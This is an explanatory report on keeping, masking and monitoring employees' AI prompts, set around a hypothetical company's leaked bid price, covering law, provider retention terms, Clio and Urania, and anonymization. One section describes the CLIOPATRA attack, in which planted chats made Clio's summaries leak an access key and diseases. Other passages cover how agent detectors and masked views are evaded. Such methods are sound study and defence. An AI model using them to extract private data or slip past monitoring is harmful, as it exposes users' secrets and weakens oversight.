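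None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms. The amendment's official text on EUR-Lex exempts most systems already in use by those dates, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

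Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose, and organizations may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. The amended AI Act leaves these rules in place. Its duty to keep a record of events for at least six months doesn't by itself justify keeping every prompt for that long, although datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules.

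Either rule could change Brackwell's plans. The amendment lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep any data it needs to check compliance, which could override a deletion schedule. A separate bill to amend the GDPR was awaiting final approval in July, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

National employment law adds more limits. In France, employers must tell employees about any device used to collect personal information about them. *Detecting Shadow AI* explains that a French company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council before introducing tools that can monitor them. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive.

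China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer it to the public. Article 11 forbids these companies from unlawfully retaining prompts and usage records that could identify a user. Because it bars only unlawful retention, it doesn't stop them from keeping records that another law requires.

Public bodies may have to keep records. When European police use a high-risk AI system to identify someone from recorded footage, Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require them to document each use in the police file and show that documentation to regulators on request. But if police ask for authorization to search for a suspect and are refused, they will have to stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

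### Keeping less text

Most of these rules let a company keep metadata longer than text. Brackwell might delete prompts after 30 days and keep the account, time, size and route of each request for a year. In March, the investigator could then list everyone who had used an AI tool in the Tarnbrook project folder in January, and might notice an unusually large upload at two in the morning. But nobody could find out who had typed "47 million", or any other phrase, because the text would have been deleted.

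Metadata is safer to keep than text, but not harmless, since records of who had looked up whom helped Bernard and colleagues predict acquisitions.

A company can also keep the full text only for events that a filter flags. Palo Alto Networks' software, for example, can store an evidence file whenever a prompt or attachment matches a rule about sensitive data. An investigator could then read a prompt that contained a customer's bank details, but not one that looked harmless when someone sent it. The prompt that gave away Brackwell's limit might have been a request to calculate the return on a purchase at £47 million, with no name or password for a filter to catch.

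*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence of how much a filter can miss. It compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate model's judgment of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers flagged only 31% of one group of conversations, which involved role-play with sensitive themes. If Anthropic had kept text only for flagged conversations, it would have lost the other 69%. Newer classifiers may do better.

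The classifiers also flagged harmless conversations, including requests for help with résumés and job applications, possibly because these contain so much personal information. At Brackwell, a filter with the same fault would delete most routine prompts but keep those that employees would least want their employer to read, such as requests for help applying for other jobs.

### Hiding the text that remains

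If Brackwell keeps the text, it can at least limit who sees it. Palo Alto Networks shows most administrators a *masked view*, with sensitive details removed and the prompt cut to 2,000 characters. Only superusers and data security administrators can open the original, after they acknowledge a warning. A company that adopts this design should also record each time someone opens an original, and keep that record where that person can't edit it.

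Someone with only the masked view can't investigate a leak if the one clue is a name the software has hidden. Long prompts are also a problem. Lind's question about the price export, with the material the agent added, came to 18,412 tokens, or roughly 70,000 characters, so a 2,000-character view would show less than 3% of it.

A masked view is also easy to bypass if other features use the full text. In Palo Alto Networks' product, searches cover the whole prompt, so an administrator could search for "Tarnbrook" and find prompts that mention it beyond the 2,000-character limit. Exported spreadsheets and the copies that the software can forward to a company's central security system also contain the full prompts. The product makes no audit entry when someone turns prompt analysis on or off, so Brackwell would need another way to notice that a dishonest administrator had stopped the logging.

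Encryption with *split keys* prevents any one person from reading the log. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 1,200. Brackwell picks a random slope, say 35, and draws a line that starts at 1,200 and rises by 35 at each step. The heads of security, legal and personnel each receive one point on the line:

| Holder | Step | Value |
|---|---|---|
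| Security | 1 | 1,235 |
| Legal | 2 | 1,270 |
| Personnel | 3 | 1,305 |

Any two of them can work out the slope and follow the line back to 1,200. A single point could lie on a line starting at any number. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so a single point reveals nothing about the key.

If Brackwell used a different key for each employee and day, two holders could open Lind's prompts from January 12 without exposing anyone else's. But they would have to know whose prompts to open. Neither the investigator's search for "47 million" nor an automatic alert for stolen passwords would work on the encrypted text. Split keys also don't work for an investigation that must be kept secret from the holders, for example because two of the three are suspects. They offer little protection from a court, which can order the company to decrypt the prompts.

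*Tamper-evident hashes* protect a log from alteration but don't hide it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different one. The log links the fingerprints in a chain:

*new chain value = hash(previous chain value, hash(random number, entry))*

If someone alters an old entry, every later chain value stops matching. Brackwell has to store the latest value outside the log, because an intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate the chain.

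The company can delete an entry's text and its random number but keep the inner hash, and the chain will still pass verification. This helps the company delete data under the GDPR while letting an auditor confirm that nobody has rewritten the rest. Prompts are often easy to guess, so without the random number, a thief could hash "Draft an offer for Tarnbrook Valves" and see whether the result was in the log.

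If Brackwell kept only the hashes, it could confirm that a copy of a prompt from someone's laptop was genuine, as long as the random number had survived with the copy. It couldn't search the prompts or recover one that everybody had deleted. A chain also can't reveal a prompt that never entered the log, such as one sent from a personal phone.

### Clio and monitoring in aggregate

A company may not need to read individual prompts if it only wants to know what people use AI for. Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024 and has since renamed Anthropic Insights, was an early system for this. It works in five steps:

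1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Simple facts, like the number of messages, need no model.
2. Software converts one of these answers, usually the topic, into an embedding, and sorts the conversations into clusters with similar meanings.
3. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
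4. The system arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, where they can color the clusters by language, growth or other features.

Clio has four layers of protection meant to keep private details out of the result. It instructs the models to omit these details when they summarize a conversation, and again when they describe a cluster. It discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains something private. Tamkin and colleagues count information that could identify a small business as private, along with information about individuals.

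If Clio processed a question about how much to offer for Tarnbrook, its first step might reduce the question to "asks for help valuing a company". The analyst would see only a cluster of similar requests.

In a test, Clio put 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

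Clio can find patterns that nobody would notice in a single conversation. For example, it grouped many accounts' requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them.

To do this, however, Anthropic had to turn off some of the protections. Its safety runs omit the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorized staff can trace results back to accounts and then read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. Clio therefore reduces how many people read the text, but the text must still exist when Clio runs and be kept afterwards if anyone is to follow up.

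Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio, when used with all its protections, can't find a single case of extreme misuse. It could also miss the prompt containing "47 million", which may have been the only one of its kind.

It can also be hard to tell when a summary is wrong. In 2026, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) each study about 250,000 conversations through the system. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that badly worded questions put conversations in misleading categories. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. For instance, a question that asks what went wrong in each conversation will produce a reported problem even where there was none. If Brackwell's managers saw a cluster called "employees sharing confidential prices", they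 could not check it without opening the prompts.

### Attacks on the summaries

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested whether an outsider could extract a secret from Clio's summaries. The attacker knew a few facts about the victim and planted chats among those Clio would analyze, to make the published description reveal the secret. They ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, using synthetic victims and real background chats.

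In one test, the victim had asked a model to build an application and included the company's name and an access key. The attacker knew the company and the type of application. When the system ran on Claude models and included 1,000 background chats, the attacker recovered the key in 56 of 100 cases. The victim's prompts explicitly asked for the key to appear unchanged, which may have made the first summary more likely to include it.

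The other tests used medical chats. Across four model families, the attacker confidently extracted the victim's disease from 163 clusters. Clio's privacy check flagged none of these clusters and gave more than half of them its best score.

The attack succeeded much less often as the number of chats grew. With Claude models, it found the disease in 26% of cases when there were 1,000 chats but only 2% when there were 100,000, although every answer it gave was still correct.

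Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical against the real system. It argues in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that an attacker wouldn't know a study's dates or questions in advance, and that the planted chats would have to be randomly sampled from a huge volume of traffic and then get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design, and that an attacker can disguise the leaked fact as a harmless-looking topic.

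Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing for a service with millions of users, but it wouldn't apply to a similar system at Brackwell. Brackwell might produce a few thousand prompts a month, which is close to the conditions in which the attack worked best. Any employee could plant prompts, and anyone with access to the dashboard could read the results.

Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters it was about to publish. They identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project by its distinctive wording. Anthropic thinks a private tool is very unlikely to be exposed this way, because many unrelated people would have to use it and the studies excluded business customers. That reasoning may not apply at Brackwell, where everyone might use the same private tool.

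### A mathematical guarantee, and whom it protects

*Urania* (2025) replaces Clio's informal protections with *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result. The system adds random noise when it groups conversations and when it picks the keywords that describe each group. For any conversation and any possible set of results, the guarantee is:

*P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ*

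Here *P* is a probability, *δ* is a very small allowance for failure, and *ε* sets the strength of the protection. Ignoring *δ*, including a conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely if *ε* is 1. If *ε* is 25, the limit is about 72 billion times, so the guarantee provides almost no protection.

Annamalai and colleagues nevertheless found that Urania helped at such weak settings. With Claude models, when their attack reported a disease, it was correct 100% of the time against Clio, 65% against Urania with *ε* at 50, and 48% with *ε* at 25. The noise made Urania name diseases that weren't in the chats, so the attacker could no longer trust the answer. One of the three researchers works at Google, which uses Urania.

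Google has used Urania to study requests to its Nano Banana image generator without letting the researchers look at individual conversations or images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that evaluators in earlier tests preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without the privacy guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues point out that Urania covers fewer topics, and rare topics may be what a security team most wants to see.

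The guarantee covers one conversation at a time, but a company's secrets often appear in many. For 50 conversations about the same purchase, the *ε* in the formula becomes 50 times larger, so even a strict setting of 1 becomes 50, which gives almost no guarantee that the summaries would hide the Tarnbrook bid. They could conceal which employees worked on it and still list "valuing a valve manufacturer" among the company's fastest-growing topics. Anthropic does count exposing a recognizable company's unannounced plans as a harm, but a dashboard built for one company's managers doesn't include other companies' conversations that could help hide those plans.

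When groups are small, a reader can also sometimes work out what the system has hidden. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. In a department of six people, colleagues might guess whose it was.

### Watching for agents without reading their prompts

All these methods assume that the company receives the prompts. If an employee runs an unapproved agent from a laptop, its traffic may never pass through the company's gateway. *Detecting Shadow AI* tested a Windows program called Agent Detector, which looks for such agents without reading any content. It checks which programs are running, what is installed, how AI tools are configured, and whether a program is connected to a known AI service. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice about company policy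 but doesn't block anything.

In five rounds of tests, Agent Detector found all 12 synthetic agents in most rounds and flagged none of the nine ordinary workloads. Two simpler rules based only on program behavior each flagged four of the nine, including a routine software installation. The results overstate how well Agent Detector works, because the researchers had used some of the same cases to correct it, ran every test on one workstation, and scanned seconds after each agent started.

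Agent Detector did worse when the timing was less favorable, detecting an agent that connected only occasionally in 15 of 40 scans. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux environment on the same laptop, and one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary. Some AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites. The program could recognize a continuous connection to one of these services for less than five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss it.

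Even without any text, hourly results for a named employee form a timeline of when that person works with an agent. The timeline may be wrong, because some AI products run background services that Agent Detector reports as active when nobody is using them. The researchers therefore treat how long to keep the results and who may search them as part of the system's design.

An organization could also monitor network traffic, though it gives only uncertain clues about what an agent is doing. *ANT* contains 3,114 recorded agent runs, some of them hacking tasks. It tested whether 13 existing methods could identify the malicious runs from encrypted traffic. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious, so labeling every run harmless would also have been about 90% accurate. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

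One of the better methods caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged about two of the 189 harmless ones. Where malicious runs are rare, most of its alarms would still be false, and a company would need some other record to tell which were real.

Brackwell's investigator might learn from device or traffic monitoring that an agent was running on Lind's laptop on the evening of January 12 and sent an unusual amount of data, but not whether the data included the £47 million limit. After an alarm like this, Brackwell could start keeping the full text of that agent's prompts, but starting in March would not capture the prompts from January.

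## What do shorter retention and sending less data achieve?

Brackwell can set the retention period for its own log but not for its providers' logs. It can reduce what providers hold by getting them to delete prompts sooner or by putting less in the prompts. Early deletion helps against someone who breaks in after the deletion. Leaving a secret out of the prompt also helps against someone already reading the traffic when the prompt arrives.

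### What the contracts promise

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer some form of zero data retention (ZDR) to businesses that use their models through an API or a cloud service.

| Company | Default storage | Flagged content | Who can get ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | API customers that OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Up to two years | API customers, by arrangement with its sales team |
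| Google Cloud | For most Gemini models, a cache lasting up to 24 hours | Up to 90 days, unless the customer has a Master Agreement | Mainly Master Agreement customers, after they turn off caching and other storage |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Up to 30 days | Staff may review a sample | Approved customers with certain contracts |

Customers that OpenAI approves can choose between ZDR and a weaker setting called Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep prompts out of the abuse-monitoring logs, but the weaker one still lets OpenAI store prompts for features that need storage.

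Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company deletes API prompts and completions within 30 days by default. Its *API and data retention* says the company doesn't retain them by default, except for its most capable models. Both statements can be true, but Brackwell should plan for 30 days.

Anthropic keeps data from its office products much longer. It keeps an Enterprise customer's chats indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. It also keeps transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions run on employees' laptops for six years by default if employers can access them through its Compliance API. Sessions covered by ZDR are exempt. A company could negotiate ZDR for the software it builds and still have years of staff conversations on Anthropic's servers.

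If a customer has accepted Google's standard online terms, Google may store prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, and authorized employees may read them. Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt by default.

It is unclear whether Microsoft stores every prompt or only some of the suspicious ones. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee tells a customer that the service retains prompts and completions for up to 30 days. Elsewhere, Microsoft says it captures a sample of prompts when its algorithms flag a possible violation. According to IntuitionLabs, zero data retention requires Microsoft's approval and either an Enterprise Agreement or a Microsoft Customer Agreement.

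### Features and models that ZDR leaves out

A zero-data-retention contract covers only certain features, and a developer can use one it doesn't cover without noticing. OpenAI's contract excludes uploaded files, batch jobs and stored conversations, some of which OpenAI keeps until the customer deletes them. Even under this contract, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review.

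Anthropic likewise excludes file storage, batch jobs and code execution from ZDR. Newer versions of its web search tool run code to filter results, so ZDR doesn't cover them unless the developer turns filtering off. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block excluded features. A Brackwell developer who updated the search tool could therefore lose ZDR for those requests without seeing an error.

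Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists further exceptions. If a model uses Google Search to support its answers, Google stores the queries for up to three days. The period is 30 days for Google Maps. Customers can't turn off either kind of storage. The Deep Research agent keeps its sessions for seven days, though customers can delete them sooner.

Google's separate Gemini API logs ordinary requests by default for projects created since October 26, 2026, though the owner can turn logging off, according to Google's *Data logging and sharing*. These logs are private to the customer's project, but they are still another copy of the data.

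Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists models from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the 5.2 versions released in November. Anthropic rejects requests to Fable 5 until the customer turns retention on, and older models keep their zero-retention terms, although Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes the rule as overriding existing zero-retention agreements. Customers who want zero retention therefore have to use a less capable model.

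Retention terms for the same model can also differ between sellers. OpenAI offers ZDR on its newest models, though it reserves the right to withdraw a model from ZDR for a particular customer after written notice. If the customer buys GPT-6 Astra through Google's cloud instead, Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days unless the customer gets an exemption, which OpenAI must approve.

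### Monitoring data in the customer's own cloud

Providers say they need to keep prompts because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, about remote access. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work.

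Both companies can now look for such patterns without holding readable prompts. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, ZDR customers store the prompts on infrastructure they control. Automated systems examine related requests together and send OpenAI only the category and severity of any problem, while the customer receives the full alert.

Anthropic's version is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began rolling out in phases in the fall. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, prompts can stay in the customer's cloud account, and the customer's staff review anything the system flags. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud company bills for the storage. In the meantime, Anthropic is letting some eligible customers use the Fable models with ordinary zero data retention (ZDR).

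Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that these protections can be equivalent to ZDR. They protect almost as well as ZDR against the provider's employees and against theft from the provider's storage. But the prompts still exist, so an intruder in Brackwell's cloud account could read them and a court could order Brackwell to produce them. The provider's automated systems also need some way to read the text, and outsiders can't easily judge whether someone who took over those systems could read it too.

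Ordinary ZDR still leaves flagged content exposed, because the provider can keep it. When Brackwell's security staff test the company's own servers, their prompts may look like an attack and be flagged. Anthropic could keep those prompts for two years, so the Brackwell data it holds longest might be a list of the company's weaknesses.

### What deletion saves from an intruder

Suppose a company much larger than Brackwell sends 50,000 prompts a day. An intruder who can read both the stored logs and the live traffic gets:

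*Prompts exposed = 50,000 × (R + D)*

If a provider keeps prompts for *R* days, an intruder who stays for *D* days gets *R* + *D* days of prompts. At 50,000 prompts a day and with 30-day retention, an intruder present for one day gets 31 days of prompts, or 1.55 million. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the same intruder gets one day of prompts, or 50,000, a reduction of 30/31, or about 97%.

| Intruder stays for | 30-day retention | 7-day retention | ZDR | Reduction from 30 days to ZDR |
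|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.55 million | 0.40 million | 0.05 million | 97% |
| 30 days | 3.00 million | 1.85 million | 1.50 million | 50% |
| 120 days | 7.50 million | 6.35 million | 6.00 million | 20% |

Zero data retention (ZDR) helps less the longer an intruder goes unnoticed, so quick detection and short retention reinforce each other. None of the three breached providers that Dragos found had noticed its own break-in, which suggests that long intrusions are a realistic risk.

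The formula also applies only if the intruder can reach both the stored logs and the live traffic. ZDR leaves nothing to steal for a thief who can copy only stored logs, but it makes no difference against one who can read only live requests, like the attacker who took over a server at Phala. A provider may also break its promise, as MiniMax's stored links showed.

Counting prompts understates how much ZDR protects against aggregation. Suppose the four harmless-looking questions that pointed to Brackwell's purchase of Tarnbrook Valves were spread at random over six weeks. An intruder who broke in on the last day would find, on average, about three of them with 30-day retention but only 0.1 with ZDR. In the earlier example, three clues raised the probability of a planned acquisition from 1% to 56%.

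For agents, however, the count overstates the benefit, because a single prompt intercepted today may repeat a password that the agent read last week.

### One prompt before and after

Sending less means changing the prompt before it leaves the company. Suppose Mara Lind writes:

> Tarnbrook Valves is asking £44 million, and we can go to £47 million. It earns £5.5 million a year, and closing its Leeds foundry would save another £1.1 million. What annual return would we get at each price? The accounts are on erp-prod-02, password Tern4471.

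Software on Brackwell's side could turn this into:

> [COMPANY_1] is asking 100, and we can go to 106.8. It earns 12.5 a year, and closing one of its sites would save another 2.5. What annual return would we get at each price?

The correct answer to both versions is 15% at the asking price and about 14% at the limit. The change involved four operations:

- Blocking: the password and server name are gone, since the calculation doesn't need them. If an agent did need the database, a program on the laptop could insert the password after the model had written the command.
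- Consistent placeholders: "[COMPANY_1]" stands for Tarnbrook throughout, and the software puts the real name back into the answer.
- Generalizing: the Leeds foundry has become one of several sites.
- Scaling: each amount is divided by £440,000, which leaves the percentages unchanged.

A filter can find most passwords by their format, but recognizing that the foundry matters takes some understanding. A small model running on the company's own machines could make that judgment and rewrite the prompt. *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) cites an earlier system of this kind, PAPILLON, which cut the leakage of personal information to the outside model from 100% to 7.5% while maintaining response quality.

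The rewritten prompt still reveals that someone is valuing an acquisition, would pay 6.8% more than the asking price and may close a site. If the prompt came from a company account, the provider also knows the buyer is Brackwell. If Brackwell later announces that it paid £44 million, anyone who kept the prompt can undo the scaling and learn that it would have paid £47 million.

If "[COMPANY_1]" meant Tarnbrook in every employee's prompts for months, someone reading the logs could use the placeholder to find all the prompts about the project. Changing the placeholder for each conversation avoids this, but then a model can't connect related work across conversations.

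Unlike ZDR, masking works equally well however long the intruder stays. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a password. Over 120 days of live traffic, the larger company would send 6,000 such prompts, and a filter with 95% recall would let through 300. That is a far greater reduction than the 20% from ZDR, but a thief may need only one working password.

### Details that build up over a conversation

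Most masking tools inspect each message separately. CAMP, which Panjwani published in April 2026, keeps a running record of the personal details a user has disclosed. Each type of detail has a weight: 0.60 for a name, 0.50 for a location and 0.30 for an employer. The score after each message is:

*Score = sum of w × (1 + 0.3 × d)*

For each type of detail, *w* is its weight and *d* is the number of other types disclosed so far. A name alone scores 0.60. Adding a city raises the score to (0.60 + 0.50) × 1.3, or 1.43, and adding an employer raises it to (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.30) × 1.6, or 2.24. Once the score reaches a threshold, set at 2.0 in the main test, CAMP replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones. It keeps the list of replacements on the company's side and restores the real details in the answers. CAMP never sends some details, such as card and bank account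 numbers, whatever the score.

Panjwani tested CAMP on four synthetic conversations of seven to ten messages, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the outside model. Panjwani reports that CAMP exposed no real details, while Presidio, Microsoft's open-source masking tool, exposed three to six types of real details per conversation.

The zero can't be right for everything the provider received, because CAMP sends messages unchanged until the score reaches the threshold. In the example above, the real name and city would already have gone out. In one of the four tests, the score passed 1.5 at message 3, but CAMP didn't start replacing details until message 5. Someone with the provider's log could compare the requests before and after the switch and match each invented name to the real one. ZDR would make that comparison harder, because the earlier requests would no longer be in storage.

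The comparison with Presidio is also doubtful, because CAMP uses Presidio with some added rules to find the details. A company could give Presidio the same rules and have it mask everything it finds, starting with the first message.

Panjwani reports that the answers remained coherent and appropriate in all four conversations but gives no score for their quality. CAMP also can't detect a fact that the user implies but doesn't state. It wouldn't flag four departments asking about mergers, because none of their questions contains a personal detail.

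### How much can a rewrite remove?

Li, Wen and Li (2026) measured both the protection and the loss from anonymizing real text in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. They used 53 interviews published by Anthropic in which an AI agent had already linked the speaker to a specific person or small group. They rewrote the interviews with several methods, then had three models with web search try to identify the speakers again.

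Their own method, AURA, first searches for details that might identify the speaker. One model rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those details. The software records which passages changed, and a model writes several replacements for just those passages. AURA then picks the version that reveals the least, breaking ties in favor of the one that loses the least useful content.

Li and colleagues paired facts about each speaker with things the speaker had said, then counted how many of the 4,758 pairs a model could still recover.

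| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with minimal instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier repeated-rewriting method | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with an open-weight model | 2 to 7 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strict setting | 0 | 0.0% |
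| Random word replacement, loosest setting | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

Each range spans the results from the three attacking models. Presidio, the cheapest option, left about half to three-quarters of the speakers identifiable. A single rewrite with detailed instructions did little better, probably because the instructions also specified what to preserve.

AURA's advantage came mostly from looking for a wider range of details. When Li and colleagues restricted it to the same eight attributes as the earlier method and used the same model for both, AURA protected speakers about as well as the earlier method and kept 6.4 percentage points more information, with a margin of error from 0.1 to 12.7 points.

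These interviews were chosen because they were easy to identify, so the rates don't apply to ordinary prompts. The test also measured how much a researcher could still learn from the text, not how well a model could answer it. Human reviewers judged 86.9% of 122 rewrites faithful to the original. The errors in the rest might be tolerable in interview research, but an altered condition in a contract would not be.

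An open-weight model can do AURA's rewriting on a company's own machines, but the first step used a model with web search. If that model searched for an unusual phrase from Brackwell's prompt, the search could reveal the detail AURA was supposed to hide.

### How little a model needs

In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) study the loss of answer quality from sending less data. For each prompt, they searched for the version that revealed the least while still getting a satisfactory response. They tested nine models on real chats from two collections and on legal and medical questions with one correct answer.

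GPT-5 maintained its quality with 85.7% redaction, so it apparently didn't need about six of every seven sensitive details. Smaller open-weight models needed more of those details. This is encouraging for companies that send prompts to a large outside model, but a model that needs fewer details can presumably also infer more from the ones that remain.

Finding the smallest sufficient prompt is difficult. If each of ten details can be kept, made vaguer or removed, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible versions. The search also has to test versions on the model that will answer the prompt. If that model belonged to the provider, testing would send the provider details that the search is meant to withhold.

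A company would want a local model to predict which details a prompt needs without testing the prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that models did this poorly. The models tended to make a detail vaguer when they could have removed it, so they shared too much. In Lind's prompt, such a model might change "Leeds foundry" to "a foundry in northern England", although the calculation needs neither the place nor the type of site.

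### Splitting the work

Brackwell could also divide its prompts so that no provider receives them all. If it sent each of the four merger questions to one of three providers at random, the chance that some provider got all four would be only 1 in 27, but the chance that some provider got at least three would be 1 in 3.

Splitting prompts among providers also means that more companies hold data that could leak. If each provider has an independent 5% chance of a breach in a given year, using one provider carries a 5% chance that everything leaks. With three, the chance that at least one leaks is about 14%, but the chance that all three do is about 0.01%. Splitting therefore helps protect a plan that only makes sense to someone who has most of the pieces, but it makes a password more likely to leak if staff paste it into prompts at every provider.

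Dividing prompts among several accounts at one provider achieves less than dividing them among providers. The provider may be able to connect the accounts through billing details or network addresses, and Pham and colleagues' experiment showed that a provider can partly group conversations by their content. A router that divides prompts among providers receives all of them.

### Why free text rarely gets a guarantee

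None of the masking and rewriting methods above comes with proof that a reader can't recover the secret. *Differential privacy*, the mathematical limit described in the previous section, does give a guarantee, and it works well for totals. If Brackwell reports how many employees asked legal questions last month, adding a little random noise can hide whether Lind was one of them without making the total too inaccurate to use.

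A single prompt isn't pooled with other records that could mask it, so a strict privacy guarantee would have to disguise the whole text. A question about Tarnbrook's price and a question about the lunch menu would have to produce nearly the same range of disguised texts, which would leave the model unable to answer either one.

DP-MLM, the random word replacement in Li and colleagues' table, protects one word at a time. At its strict setting, *ε* is 10 for each word, so a given replacement can be up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely for one original word as for another. For a prompt of 100 words, the values add up to 1,000, which makes the guarantee for the whole prompt practically meaningless. Yet even at this setting, none of the information in the interviews could be recovered.

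The attackers identified nobody at that setting, so the method hid the speakers from people searching the web. But with only 53 interviews, the true identification rate could still be as high as about 6%. Hiding a customer from a provider may be harder because the provider can compare the garbled text with the customer's earlier prompts. The provider in Pham and colleagues' test still recognized many developers this way despite DP-MLM.

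## What does running the model on one's own or sealed hardware achieve?

Even if Brackwell masks its prompts carefully, a provider still receives the rest of the text. *Self-hosting* means running a model on machines the organization controls, so no provider has to receive the prompts. It requires an open-weight model, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the parameters of their leading models. The Decoder also notes that no provider can change a self-hosted model or shut it down.

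### Which readers remain

Suppose Brackwell puts a model in its own server room. The five possible readers of its prompts would then stand as follows:

| Reader | After self-hosting |
|---|---|
| Provider, router or inference host | Gone, unless the agent's tools call an outside service |
| Insider | Remains, and now includes whoever runs the model server |
| Outside intruder | Remains, but has to break into Brackwell |
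| Network observer | Sees no model traffic outside the building, unless staff connect from elsewhere |
| Authority with legal power | Has to go to Brackwell, which will usually know about the demand |

Brackwell probably has fewer security staff than OpenAI, so its server may be easier to break into. But the server is a less attractive target than a host with thousands of customers, and Brackwell could examine its own machine after an attack. The break-ins that Dragos found show that a host may be no better than Brackwell at noticing an intruder.

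Moving the model doesn't remove the transcripts that a coding agent saves on Mara Lind's laptop, or the copies that monitoring software sends to an outside firm. Claude Code's web tool still sends site names to Anthropic by default. An agent that searches the web also gives its search terms to the search company, and Gurung and colleagues found that these terms alone can expose a private figure.

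The server software needs checking too. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a command for running Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. One option in the command turns on prefix caching, which makes possible the timing leak between users described earlier. Another lets code that comes with the downloaded model run on the server. Brackwell should review that code before running it, and block the server from connecting to the internet. By default, vLLM also reports usage statistics to its developers, such as the type of hardware and model, though not the prompts. An administrator can turn this reporting off.

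### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones, based on when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of AI benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

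A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

The practical gap is smaller for some companies. A company that refuses Anthropic's 30-day retention and doesn't qualify for an exception can't use the Fable models, so it should compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with the models available under zero data retention, which include OpenAI's newest.

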